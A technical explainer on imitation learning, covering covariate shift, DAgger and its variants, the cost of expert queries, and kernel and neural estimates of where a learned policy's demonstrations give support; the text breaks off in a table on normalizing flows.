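# Estimating where a learned policy can be trusted, and using the estimate to decide when to ask an expert

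## Learning from demonstrations and the cost of asking an expert

Imitation learning methods train a robot, vehicle or program to do a task by copying examples of someone doing it. The learned controller, or policy, works mainly in situations that resemble the examples. In other situations it still produces an action at every step, with no sign in the action itself that it may be unreliable. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate where a policy can be trusted, and to use the estimate to decide when to ask an expert for help.

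### Copying an expert

A car learning to follow a track is at each moment in some *state*, for instance its position on the track, heading and speed. Often the car has only a camera image, which shows only part of the state. An *action* is a steering command. A *policy* is a rule that maps the current state or image to an action. The *expert*, which many papers call the "supervisor", is the person or program whose driving the car should copy and who can supply the right action on request. One drive of T steps is an *episode*, and a recorded drive by the expert is a *demonstration*.

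The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. The expert drives while a recorder stores each state and the action the expert takes in it, and a standard supervised learning algorithm then fits a function that predicts the action from the state. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to define good driving, since it is hard to specify how a car should trade off staying on the road against avoiding other vehicles (Laskey, 2018, *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*).

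Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried this on nearly the same example as above. They used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off at any point. A person steered with a joystick, and a linear model learned to predict the joystick position from a shrunken game image, five times a second. The cloned policy fell off the track, which is unsurprising for such a simple model, but extra laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls. The expert's laps were all very similar, and none of them showed how to get back from the edge.

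### Why small errors grow

A cloned policy makes small errors, such as steering the car slightly to the left of where the expert would be. The expert was rarely there, so the training data contain few examples from that position. The next error is therefore likely to be larger, and the car drifts further. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches by itself is called *covariate shift*.

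Laskey writes the policy's error on the states it visits as the sum of its error on the training states (ordinary generalization error) and the difference between these two errors (covariate shift). More demonstrations of the same kind shrink the first term but may leave the second unchanged, which fits what happened to the kart.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let each step of bad driving cost at most 1. Then the policy's total cost over an episode of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

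The car stays on the expert's path until its first mistake, so the chances of a first mistake, added over all T steps, come to at most Tε. After that mistake, the car may be in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound of T²ε. With five decisions a second, a twenty-second drive has T = 100. If ε is 0.001, a car that stayed on the expert's states would make 0.1 mistakes per drive on average, while the bound allows an extra cost of 10. For a drive twice as long, the figures are 0.2 and 40. The bound is tight, since in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

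### Training on the states the policy reaches

If the trouble is that the policy meets states without labels, the obvious remedy is to label those states. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded pairs.
2. The current policy drives the car and visits whatever states its own actions lead to.
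3. The expert gives the correct action for every state on that drive. The car does not carry out these actions; they serve only as labels.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones.
5. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs. In a variant, the car follows the expert's action at randomly chosen steps, and the fraction of such steps falls each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better one would never visit.

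Each round on the floating track used one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never fell off after fifteen.

The theory behind this compares two drives. In one, the policy drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. The drives differ only in who acts at step t. There is no extra cost if the policy and expert would choose the same action there, and otherwise the extra cost is at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert does all the driving afterwards. Moving the handover point from the start of the episode to its end takes T such comparisons, so the policy's total extra cost is at most uTε. This bound is linear in T, provided u does not grow with T. With u = 3 and the earlier numbers, the extra cost is at most 0.3, against 10 for cloning.

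This argument depends on two conditions. The first is that ε now measures error on the states the *policy* visits. Cloning doesn't control this error, but DAgger does, because each round scores the policy on the states it has just produced. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the sequence has an error on its own states close to that of the best single policy for all the data collected. Their proof needs a learning rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight (a "no-regret" rule), and the result is useful only if some available policy can copy the expert well across all those states. The second condition is that u is small, meaning the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. This is plausible on a wide track, but beside a cliff one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode,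 so u grows to the size of T and the advantage over cloning disappears.

### How the two results have held up

Both are worst-case bounds, and later work has revised them in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can also achieve linear growth in T if it uses the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, the class of policies contains the expert's, and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. Under these conditions, interactive methods have no general advantage when expert data is counted in whole demonstrated drives.

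Whether asking beats cloning depends on how labels are counted, though. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted single labelled states and proved that asking does beat cloning when the expert can recover from mistakes at low cost and an interactive label does not cost too much more than a recorded one. Roughly, the ratio of the two label costs must stay well below the largest possible total cost of an episode divided by the cost of one mistake. For the car above, that limit is 100 divided by 3, or about 33. On several of their simulated walking and running tasks, the interactive method, with half as many labels, matched or beat cloning.

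The T² bound is of little use for steering, because it counts an action as correct only if it equals the expert's, and a predicted steering angle almost never does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The paper also describes two ways to reduce this error without asking an expert for help. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better in simulations, and demonstrations that spread widely enough over the state space limit the error of plain cloning.

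So the T² result alone can make cloning look either worse or safer than it is, and the case for labelling states the policy itself reaches rests more on experiments that hold the number of labels fixed. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent one, in which a robot arm was trained to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. With 26,373 labels in both conditions, the policy succeeded 87.8% of the time when the labels included states it had reached itself, and 66.7% when they all came from the expert's runs.

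Extra labels help only if drift is the problem. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) reports two animal-tracking tasks on which cloned policies had 0% accuracy and stayed at 0% after a round of DAgger with 50 new runs per task. That is little new data, but the policies did not place a single marker in 60 test runs, so it seems more likely that the tasks were beyond the model than that the policies gradually drifted from the expert's path.

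### What a request costs

DAgger needs a label for every state the policy visits. On the kart track, twenty rounds of about 1,000 images make 20,000 labels. A person labeling the recordings at two seconds per image would need about eleven hours for one track in one game, and would spend many of those hours on straight stretches that the policy already handled well. This labeling time usually decides whether the method is usable when the expert is a person, but it hardly matters when the expert is a program, as in the object-pushing study. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that each attempt on a physical robot also takes equipment and energy, and often needs somebody to supervise it or reset the scene.

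There are two ways to ask less of the expert. In a *label query*, the expert gives the correct action for a chosen state, either while the policy keeps control or afterwards from a recording. In a *takeover*, the expert drives for a while and the recorder stores the expert's actions. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses label queries, keeping DAgger's loop but requesting labels for only some of the visited states.

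People often find takeovers more natural. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that a driver steers well because the car responds. In plain DAgger the driver's steering has no effect on the car, and in the mixed variant control switches at random between driver and policy, which feels like steering lag and can spoil the labels. Laskey also found that people struggle to give corrections after the fact. But the linear bound does not automatically carry over to takeovers, because it assumes labels on all the states that the policy visits, and takeovers produce labels along the expert's recovery.

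The cost of takeovers depends on how the expert's time is divided up. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the burden on the expert during an episode as

B = C · (L + I)

where C is the expected number of context switches, meaning handovers from the policy to the expert; L is the delay per switch, counting both taking control and giving it back; and I is the expected number of expert actions per takeover. All times are in steps.

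Suppose the driver needs six seconds in total to look up, understand the situation and later return control. At five steps a second, L = 30. Ten takeovers of two actions each take 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 steps, or 64 seconds. Two takeovers of ten actions each take 2 × (30 + 10) = 80 steps, or 16 seconds. The driver supplies twenty actions either way. This comparison is adapted from *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by much the same team. *LazyDAgger* counts the delay in each direction separately.

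### Who decides when to ask

The formula leaves out the time a person spends watching. Whether this omission is serious depends on the *gate*, the rule for deciding in each state whether the expert steps in.

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person decides when to take over from the policy. The policy drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. HG-DAgger adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They warn that so little driving has limited statistical weight.

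Some current systems still use human gating. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot model trained with an operator who intervenes when the robot becomes unstable or clearly goes wrong. But the operator has to watch the whole time, so a lap of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 steps of attention even if the operator takes control for only 80 of them. One person cannot watch a warehouse full of robots with the same care. Kelly and colleagues also rule out the method wherever a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

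With a *robot-run gate*, software computes a score for the current state and calls the expert when the score crosses a threshold, so the expert can do something else in the meantime. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists a range of scores already in use, from classifiers that predict whether a state is safe to the spread among several policies, and *Reward-DAgger* (2026) adds one that tracks the robot's progress on its task. (*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses no gate and continuously combines the person's corrections with the policy's actions, but somebody must be present to make the corrections.) The risk of a robot-run gate is that the software may not call when help is needed, whereas a person watching might notice a danger that no score was built to detect. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

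Such a score is harder to build when the data arrive as a stream than when they are fixed, because each retraining changes how the policy drives and therefore which states it visits next. An early policy may collect many images from the left-hand edge of the track, while a later one may never go there but take the bends faster. A threshold that suited the first round can therefore be wrong by the fifth. Laskey notes that this shifting distribution can confuse standard methods for choosing what to label, and designed the SHIV algorithm with this problem in mind. SHIV requests labels for states outside an estimate of the region that the training data cover.

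There is also more than one reason to call the expert. The car may be somewhere unlike anything in its data. It may be about to steer differently from the expert, which could be harmless on a wide straight. Or it may be entering a narrow bend that it has seen fifty times and still often fails to get round. A robot-run gate needs a rule for which of these states warrant a request.

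## What the support of the demonstrations is and how kernel methods estimate it

A gate that calls the expert in unfamiliar states needs a precise definition of "unfamiliar". The usual approach is to estimate the region that the demonstrated states fill and treat every state outside it as unfamiliar.

### Support, density and level sets

Suppose the demonstrated states are random draws from a probability distribution. De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo (2012), in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels*, define the *support* of a distribution as the smallest closed set that has probability one. Some distributions have a support but no *density*, which is a function whose integral over any region gives the probability of that region. For example, if an expert drove identical laps, the states would lie on a curve in the space of positions, headings and speeds. That curve would be the support, but the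 distribution would have no density because a curve has no volume.

Where a density p(x) exists, a *level set* is the region in which p(x) is at least some value c. Raising c shrinks the region. If the designer picks c so that the region holds 95% of the probability, no other region holding 95% has a smaller volume. Swapping any part of the level set for an equally probable part outside it takes up more volume, because the density outside is lower. The level set is therefore also called a *minimum-volume set*.

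Suppose the expert's offset from the centre of the track follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The level set containing 95% of the probability extends 0.39 metres either side of the centre, and c is about 0.29 per metre. The support is the whole real line, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval.

So with this kind of noise the support is useless as a boundary, and researchers who speak of "estimating the support" usually estimate a level set. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, point out the same problem for experts who choose their actions partly at random, because their support may be the entire space of states and actions. Outliers are another reason to use a level set. If another kart once knocked the expert onto the grass, the grass is part of the support. Nobody can find the exact edge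 of the support from finite data either. A region with 0.01% of the probability belongs to the support, but 1,000 independent draws miss it about 90% of the time.

A drawback of a level set is that it leaves out states just because they are rare. A hairpin that takes up 2% of each lap may fall outside a region containing 95% of the probability, even if the expert drove it perfectly every time.

### Estimating the density, or measuring distance

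One way to find a level set is to estimate the density first and then cut it at c. *Kernel density estimation* places a small bump on each of the n training states and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (√(2π) σ)⁻ᵈ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here d is the number of coordinates in a state, and the *bandwidth* σ sets the width of each bump. The exponential on its own is the *Gaussian kernel* k(x, xᵢ), which measures how similar two states are. It equals 1 for identical states, about 0.61 for states a distance σ apart, and about 0.14 at a distance of 2σ.

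A simpler score is the distance from the current state to the nearest training state. Accepting every state within a distance ε of some training state amounts to drawing a ball of radius ε around each training state and taking all the balls together. De Vito and colleagues credit this estimator to Devroye and Wise; it converges to the support if ε shrinks slowly enough as the data grow. One stray state gets a ball of its own, however. The distance to the k-th nearest state guards against this, since it is small only where at least k training states lie close by. (The convex hull of the data is simpler still, but on a closed track it would include the infield.)

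All these density and distance estimates need training states close to the point in question, which takes a lot of data when d is large. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the states are spread evenly, a cube with sides of 0.1 contains one state in 100 when d is 2, and one in a million when d is 6. A bigger cube contains more states but smooths out more of the density's detail. For a smooth density, the cube size that best balances these two effects gives a typical error proportional to n^(−2/(4+d)). Halving the error therefore takes 2^((4+d)/2) times as much data, which is 8 times for d = 2 and 4,096 times for d = 20.

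A camera image has thousands of coordinates, but estimation is probably easier than that number suggests, because images from one track vary in only a few ways and so lie near a surface of much lower dimension. In that case, however, there may be no density to estimate on the full space, as with the identical laps.

### The one-class support vector machine

In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf et al. (2001) look for a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside, without estimating the density. Their method, now known as the *one-class support vector machine* (one-class SVM), maps each state x to a vector Φ(x) in a space with very many dimensions, possibly infinitely many. The method doesn't require computing Φ, because it uses only inner products of these vectors, which the kernel provides: ⟨Φ(x), Φ(y)⟩ = k(x, y). With a Gaussian kernel,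 every Φ(x) has length 1, and two states far apart map to nearly perpendicular vectors.

In this space the method looks for a flat boundary, or hyperplane, with most of the data on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. The *primal problem* is to

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and ρ is the threshold a state has to reach. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which training state i falls short of ρ. The designer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, and a small ν penalizes shortfalls heavily.

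To solve this, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint on a state's score and a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 to each condition ξᵢ ≥ 0, and set the derivatives of the resulting Lagrangian to zero. The derivative in w gives w = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), the one in ρ gives Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, and the one in ξᵢ gives αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn). Substituting these back leaves the *dual problem*:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

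The only unknowns now are the n weights αᵢ. Since the sum is small when the weight sits on states that resemble few others, the solution puts most of it on states near the edge of the data. The *decision function* accepts a new state x if

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ.

Training states with a positive weight are the *support vectors*, and all others drop out of the sum. A support vector whose weight is below the cap of 1/(νn) lies on the boundary, so ρ equals its score.

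The cap on the weights makes ν an upper bound on the fraction of training states outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. A state outside the boundary has ξᵢ > 0, which forces βᵢ = 0 and puts its weight at the cap. Since the weights sum to 1, at most νn states can be at the cap, and at least νn must have nonzero weight. With 1,000 images and ν = 0.05, at most 50 images fall outside and at least 50 are support vectors. At ν = 1 every weight must equal 1/n, and the score is the kernel density estimate up to a constant factor.

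*Support vector data description* (SVDD), which Tax and Duin developed at about the same time, encloses the mapped states in the smallest possible sphere but allows some to fall outside with a penalty. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared distance from Φ(x) to the sphere's centre is a constant minus twice a weighted sum of kernel values, so thresholding the distance is equivalent to thresholding the same kind of score. The two methods therefore give the same region when their settings match.

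Khan and Madden's (2013) review, *One-Class Classification*, lists two weaknesses that matter for a gate. SVDD starts to reject good but sparse states when the density varies a lot within the data, which is the hairpin problem again. Both methods also give the origin a special role, which implicitly assumes something about where abnormal states lie. With a Gaussian kernel, a score near zero means that a state resembles nothing in the data, so the assumption is that abnormal states lie far from the data. A car in its usual position with a worn tyre would not count as abnormal unless the state includes tyre wear.

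### Which region the one-class SVM finds

As the training set grows, the fraction of training states inside the boundary tends to 1 − ν, so the region covers about 1 − ν of the probability. But many regions have that much probability, and most are larger than necessary. Vert and Vert (2006) proved in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* that with a Gaussian kernel the method recovers density level sets, which are the smallest regions containing a given probability.

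They assume independent draws from a bounded density on a bounded region. They hold the strength of regularisation λ fixed (in the limit, each λ corresponds to one ν) and let σ shrink to zero as n grows, slowly enough that more and more training states lie within one bandwidth of a typical point. After rescaling so that the threshold is 1, the score then converges to

min(p(x) / 2λ, 1).

So the score is proportional to the density where the density is below 2λ, and constant where it is above. For any μ below 2λ, thresholding the score at μ/(2λ) gives an estimate of the region where p(x) ≥ μ. Vert and Vert measure the quality of this estimate by *excess mass*, the probability of a region minus μ times its volume. The true region has the largest possible excess mass, and the estimated region's excess mass converges to that maximum. This result holds for thresholds strictly below the score's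 constant value, but the usual decision function sets the threshold exactly at that value, so the theorem supports a slightly lower threshold than the standard one.

There is little theoretical reason to expect the one-class SVM to avoid the need for much more data in high dimensions, although people sometimes recommend it because it avoids density estimation. For a fairly regular density, Vert and Vert's bound on the squared error of the score shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(4+3d)). Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data for d = 2 and about four billion times as much for d = 20. This is only an upper bound, and the true error may fall faster. However, the formula assumes independent samples, and video frames recorded a fifth of a second apart are far from independent, so 1,000 frames of driving carry less information than 1,000 independent samples.

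### Three states on a line

In the theorem, σ shrinks as the data grow, but a designer with a fixed set of demonstrations has to pick one value. To see how much this choice affects the estimated support, suppose the training states are 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with a Gaussian kernel and ν = 1/3, so each weight is capped at 1.

With σ = 1, the kernel value is 0.607 for neighbouring states and 0.135 for the outer two. The solution to the dual problem is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The threshold is the score of state 0, which is 0.5 × (1 + 0.135), or about 0.568. State 1 has zero weight, but it scores 0.607 because it lies between the two support vectors. The accepted region is the whole interval from 0 to 2.

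With σ = 0.25, the kernel value between neighbouring states drops to about 0.0003. The states barely affect one another's scores, so the weights are all close to 1/3 and the threshold is about 0.333. The state 0.5 now scores only 0.09.

| State | Score with σ = 1 (threshold 0.568) | Score with σ = 0.25 (threshold 0.333) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.568, accepted | 0.333, accepted |
| 0.05 | 0.574, accepted | 0.327, rejected |
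| 0.5 | 0.604, accepted | 0.090, rejected |
| 1 | 0.607, accepted | 0.333, accepted |
| 2.5 | 0.463, rejected | 0.045, rejected |

Both columns use the same training data, which contain no evidence about what happens at 0.5, so the designer's choice of bandwidth determines how far to generalise from each demonstrated state. Both bandwidths accept all three training states, as the bound on ν allows, but the narrow one rejects almost every new state, even one only 0.05 away from a demonstration. Coverage of 1 − ν on the training states therefore does not guarantee the same coverage of new states until the data are dense compared with σ. A gate with the narrow bandwidth would call the expert almost constantly, and one with a very wide bandwidth would hardly ever call.

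Standard ways of tuning a classifier do not help much here. Khan and Madden explain that with examples of only one class, a designer can count how many good states the classifier wrongly rejects but not how many bad ones it wrongly accepts. Minimising only the first kind of error favours a region that accepts everything. Tax and Duin therefore generate artificial outliers, spread evenly through a sphere around the data. The share that the classifier accepts measures the volume of its region, so the designer can look for a small region that still contains most of the data. They report that this is feasible up to about 30 dimensions. De Vito and colleagues use a rule of thumb, setting σ to the median distance from each training state to its tenth-nearest neighbour.

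The region also depends on the units of each coordinate. If a state combines metres with radians, multiplying one coordinate by ten changes the distances between states and hence the region, much as changing σ would.

### Projecting a state onto the data

De Vito and colleagues use the map Φ differently. They check how closely some weighted sum of the mapped training states can reproduce Φ(x). Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the mapped data. The *residual* of a state is the part that the projection leaves over:

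r(x) = ‖Φ(x) − PΦ(x)‖² = k(x, x) − ‖PΦ(x)‖²

A training state has a residual of zero, and with unlimited data, so does every state in the support. For the test to be useful, states outside the support must have a positive residual. Whether they do depends on the kernel. A kernel *separates* a closed set if, for every point outside the set, its function space contains a function that is zero everywhere on the set but not at that point. The linear kernel ⟨x, y⟩ fails even on a short segment through the origin. A linear function that is zero on the segment is also zero on the rest of the line, so the test cannot detect where the segment ends.

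The Gaussian kernel also fails to separate many sets. Its functions are so smooth (analytic) that any function that is zero throughout a small ball is zero everywhere. As the demonstrations fill a region with nonzero volume, the residual therefore tends to zero outside the region too. De Vito and colleagues prove that the *Abel kernel*, exp(−‖x − y‖/σ), separates every closed set. Wang and colleagues say the Gaussian has this property, but the formula they print uses an unsquared distance, which makes it the Abel kernel.

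In the three-state example with σ = 1, the residual at state 0.5, between two demonstrated states, is about 0.02 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.46 with the Abel kernel. At state 3, beyond the data, the residuals are 0.52 and 0.86. So the Gaussian residual can still serve as a novelty score when data are finite, but it lacks the guarantee and hardly distinguishes the gaps between demonstrations from the demonstrated states.

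A practical version has to deal with the fact that the projection is unstable when it comes from a finite sample. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training states, and k(x) the list of n kernel values between x and the training states. For kernels with k(x, x) = 1, De Vito and colleagues compute

F(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ k(x)

and accept x if F(x) ≥ 1 − τ. The small number λ damps directions in which the data hardly vary. They prove that, for independent draws from a bounded region and a kernel that separates the support, the estimated set converges to the true support if λ falls to zero slowly enough. They measure this by Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one set lies from the other set. No density has to exist, so the result also covers laps that lie on a curve. But their choice of τ accepts every training state, including the one where the kart was on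 the grass. The ν of the one-class SVM exists to leave such states out.

De Vito and colleagues also compared the estimators on images. They trained each one on images of one class and measured how well its scores separated new images of that class from images of another. They used the AUC, the probability that a random image from the training class scores higher than a random image from the other class, which is 0.5 by chance. For the digits 9 and 4, the projection method reached 0.865, the one-class SVM 0.753 and the kernel density estimate 0.724. On a set of face images, the projection method came last with 0.868, against 0.882 for the one-class SVM and 0.878 for the density estimate. The one-class SVM used a bandwidth chosen for the projection method and a fixed ν of 0.9, so with better tuning it might have matched the projection method on digits.

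Wang and colleagues brought the projection method into imitation learning. They apply it to pairs of states and actions, so a familiar state with an unfamiliar action also counts as novel, and they turn the score into a reward for reinforcement learning. Their algorithm replaces the exact projection with neural networks, using a technique called random network distillation.

### What these methods cost to run

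The kernel matrix has n² entries. Twenty rounds of DAgger on the kart track produced 20,000 labels, so the matrix would have 400 million entries and take up about 3.2 gigabytes in double precision. Fitting the projection method takes on the order of n³ operations, and fitting a standard one-class SVM can take about as many. A gate that learns from new labels has to repeat the fit after each round. Kernel density estimation and nearest-neighbour distance need almost no fitting, but in their plain form they take n comparisons to score one new state. A one-class SVM compares the state only with the support vectors, while the projection method can need on the order of n² operations per state.

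Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble of one-data support vector*, try to remove the fitting step. A one-class SVM trained on a single point needs no optimisation, since its only weight must be 1. Summing such models for all the training points gives kernel density estimation again. To save time, they keep only the points least similar to the average of the data, on the view that these lie near the boundary, and either add up their scores or take the highest one. They report these results for their largest dataset, with 86,672 training points and 58,301 test points from protein data:

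| Method | Training time | Time to score the test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 7 min 57 s | 2 min 31 s | 0.861 |
| All single-point models, summed | 29 s | 8 min 55 s | 0.848 |
| One-class SVMs on 1,000 points each, combined | 2 s | 1 min 46 s | 0.861 |
| 1,000 single-point models, summed | 0.5 s | 7 s | 0.643 |
| 1,000 single-point models, highest score | 0.5 s | 7 s | 0.688 |

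When the larger class is treated as normal, the reduced method's average AUC over 27 datasets (0.611 or 0.608) is close to that of the one-class SVM (0.614), but it does clearly worse on the protein data. One likely cause is that points far from the average mark the boundary well only if the data form a single round cluster. On a closed track, the average position is in the infield, so the selected states would come mostly from the farthest parts of the track and miss its inner edge.

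The row with many small one-class SVMs is probably the more useful one for a gate, because they cut training from eight minutes to two seconds with no loss of AUC. Scoring is already fast enough, since even the full one-class SVM takes less than 3 milliseconds per point here, and a car that decides five times a second has 200 milliseconds for each decision.

Another approach is to approximate the kernel. The *Nyström method* compares each data point with a small sample of landmark points instead of with every other point, and *random Fourier features* replace Φ with a short explicit vector whose inner products are close to the kernel values. Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo (2026) study seven such approximations for a version of SVDD in *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection*.

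They also use a convolutional network to turn each image into a list of features, which the kernel then compares. Distances between raw camera images are a poor guide to familiarity, since a shadow across the road can alter more pixels than a metre of drift. Training alternates between fitting the boundary to the current features and adjusting the network so that normal images move inwards and abnormal ones outwards. This requires labelled abnormal images, which expert demonstrations do not contain. A robot can collect similar examples from its policy's own mistakes, and SHIV fits a second classifier to those.

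## Estimating support with neural networks

Kernel methods need a distance between states, and raw camera pixels are a poor basis for one. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among photographs of cats. A white cat can be closer in pixels to a white dog than to other cats.

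Neural networks can turn an image into a shorter list of features, called an *embedding*, in which distances better reflect what is in the picture. They can also compute a novelty score using an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of training states.

### Random network distillation

The most widely used neural novelty score needs two networks:

1. The designer gives a *target network* g random weights and never trains it. It maps each state to a list of K numbers.
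2. A *predictor network* f learns to reproduce those numbers on the demonstrated states.
3. The score of a new state x is the average squared error, (1/K) Σₖ (fₖ(x) − gₖ(x))².

The outputs of the network g have no meaning, but the predictor learns to match them on its training examples. Elsewhere it has not been trained to match them, so its error tends to be larger. Burda and colleagues invented this method, *random network distillation* (RND), to reward reinforcement learning programs for exploring unfamiliar states. A gate can use the same error to decide when to call an expert, as the later method RND-DAgger does.

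Scoring a state takes one pass through each network, regardless of the number of training images, and requires no stored kernel matrix.

The predictor could learn to copy the target everywhere, which would make the score zero for every state. Wang and colleagues found that this did not happen with ordinary gradient-based training in their experiments. But how far beyond the data the predictor matches the target depends on network size and training length, so these choices play much the same role as a kernel's bandwidth.

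### The link to the kernel projection

The kernel projection method scores a state by its residual, the part of Φ(x) that no weighted sum of the mapped training states can reproduce. Wang and colleagues show that RND approximates this score.

Take a random function g from the kernel's function space, where evaluating a function means taking an inner product: g(x) = ⟨g, Φ(x)⟩. Fit a function f to g by least squares over the distribution of demonstrated states, and if several functions fit equally well, choose the one with the smallest norm. The solution is f = Pg, where P is the projection onto the span of the mapped support. The error at a state x is therefore

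g(x) − f(x) = ⟨g, v(x)⟩, with v(x) = Φ(x) − PΦ(x).

If x lies in the support, v(x) is zero and so is the error. Outside the support, a separating kernel ensures that v(x) is not zero, but the error can still be zero if g happens to be perpendicular to v(x).

Suppose v(x) has only two nonzero coordinates, 0.6 and 0.2. A random function with the coordinates 1 and −3 gives an error of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and misses the novelty completely. Another with the coordinates 1 and 1 gives 0.8. This is why one random function is not enough, and why the target network has K outputs. Averaging the squared error over many random functions gives

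E[(g(x) − f(x))²] = ⟨v(x), Σ v(x)⟩, with Σ = E[g gᵀ].

If Σ is the identity, the average equals ‖v(x)‖², which is the kernel residual. In the example, that is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

The neural version loses the kernel method's guarantee at this last step because nobody knows how to draw random network weights so that Σ is the identity. If the random functions hardly vary along the second coordinate, a state with v(x) = (0, 0.6) scores close to zero, although its true residual is 0.36. The derivation also assumes a minimum-norm fit in a fixed function space, which gradient descent on an ordinary network is not guaranteed to find.

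*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the idealised case of fully trained, infinitely wide networks. It proves that half the RND score with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. That distribution is a scaled chi-squared with K degrees of freedom, so the score's standard deviation is √(2/K) times its mean, or 141% of the mean for one output and 14% for a hundred.

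In this limit, the variance depends on where the training states lie but not on their labels, so such an ensemble measures only novelty. Practical networks have finite width and learn features as they train, so the equivalence is at best approximate.

### Support as a reward

Wang and colleagues built an algorithm called Random Expert Distillation on this argument. It uses the score only to compute a reward, exp(−σ₁ × score), which reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize. It does not choose states for an expert to label. If the expert acts completely at random, the reward is the same everywhere and the method is useless.

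Their driving test is the closest to the kart example. A person drove once down a straight simulated track with obstacles placed at random in three lanes. Over five runs, the trained policy averaged a distance of 4,825 without a collision, compared with 1,033 for behaviour cloning and 7,485 for the person, who finished the track. The policy did nearly as well (4,378) when the score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. In the kernel argument, using an autoencoder amounts to replacing the random functions with the coordinates of the input.

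Both scores gave almost no reward to collisions and near-collisions, which is encouraging for a gate. But the person had avoided every obstacle, so the dangerous states in this task were also the unfamiliar ones.

### Density models and simple images

A network can also estimate the density p(x) itself, and a gate can call the expert where the density is low. A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network that maps each image x to a vector z of the same size. Training makes the vectors for the training images look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The density of an image is then

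log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes volume around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such models can give unfamiliar images a *higher* density than the images they were trained on. They measured this in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

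| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

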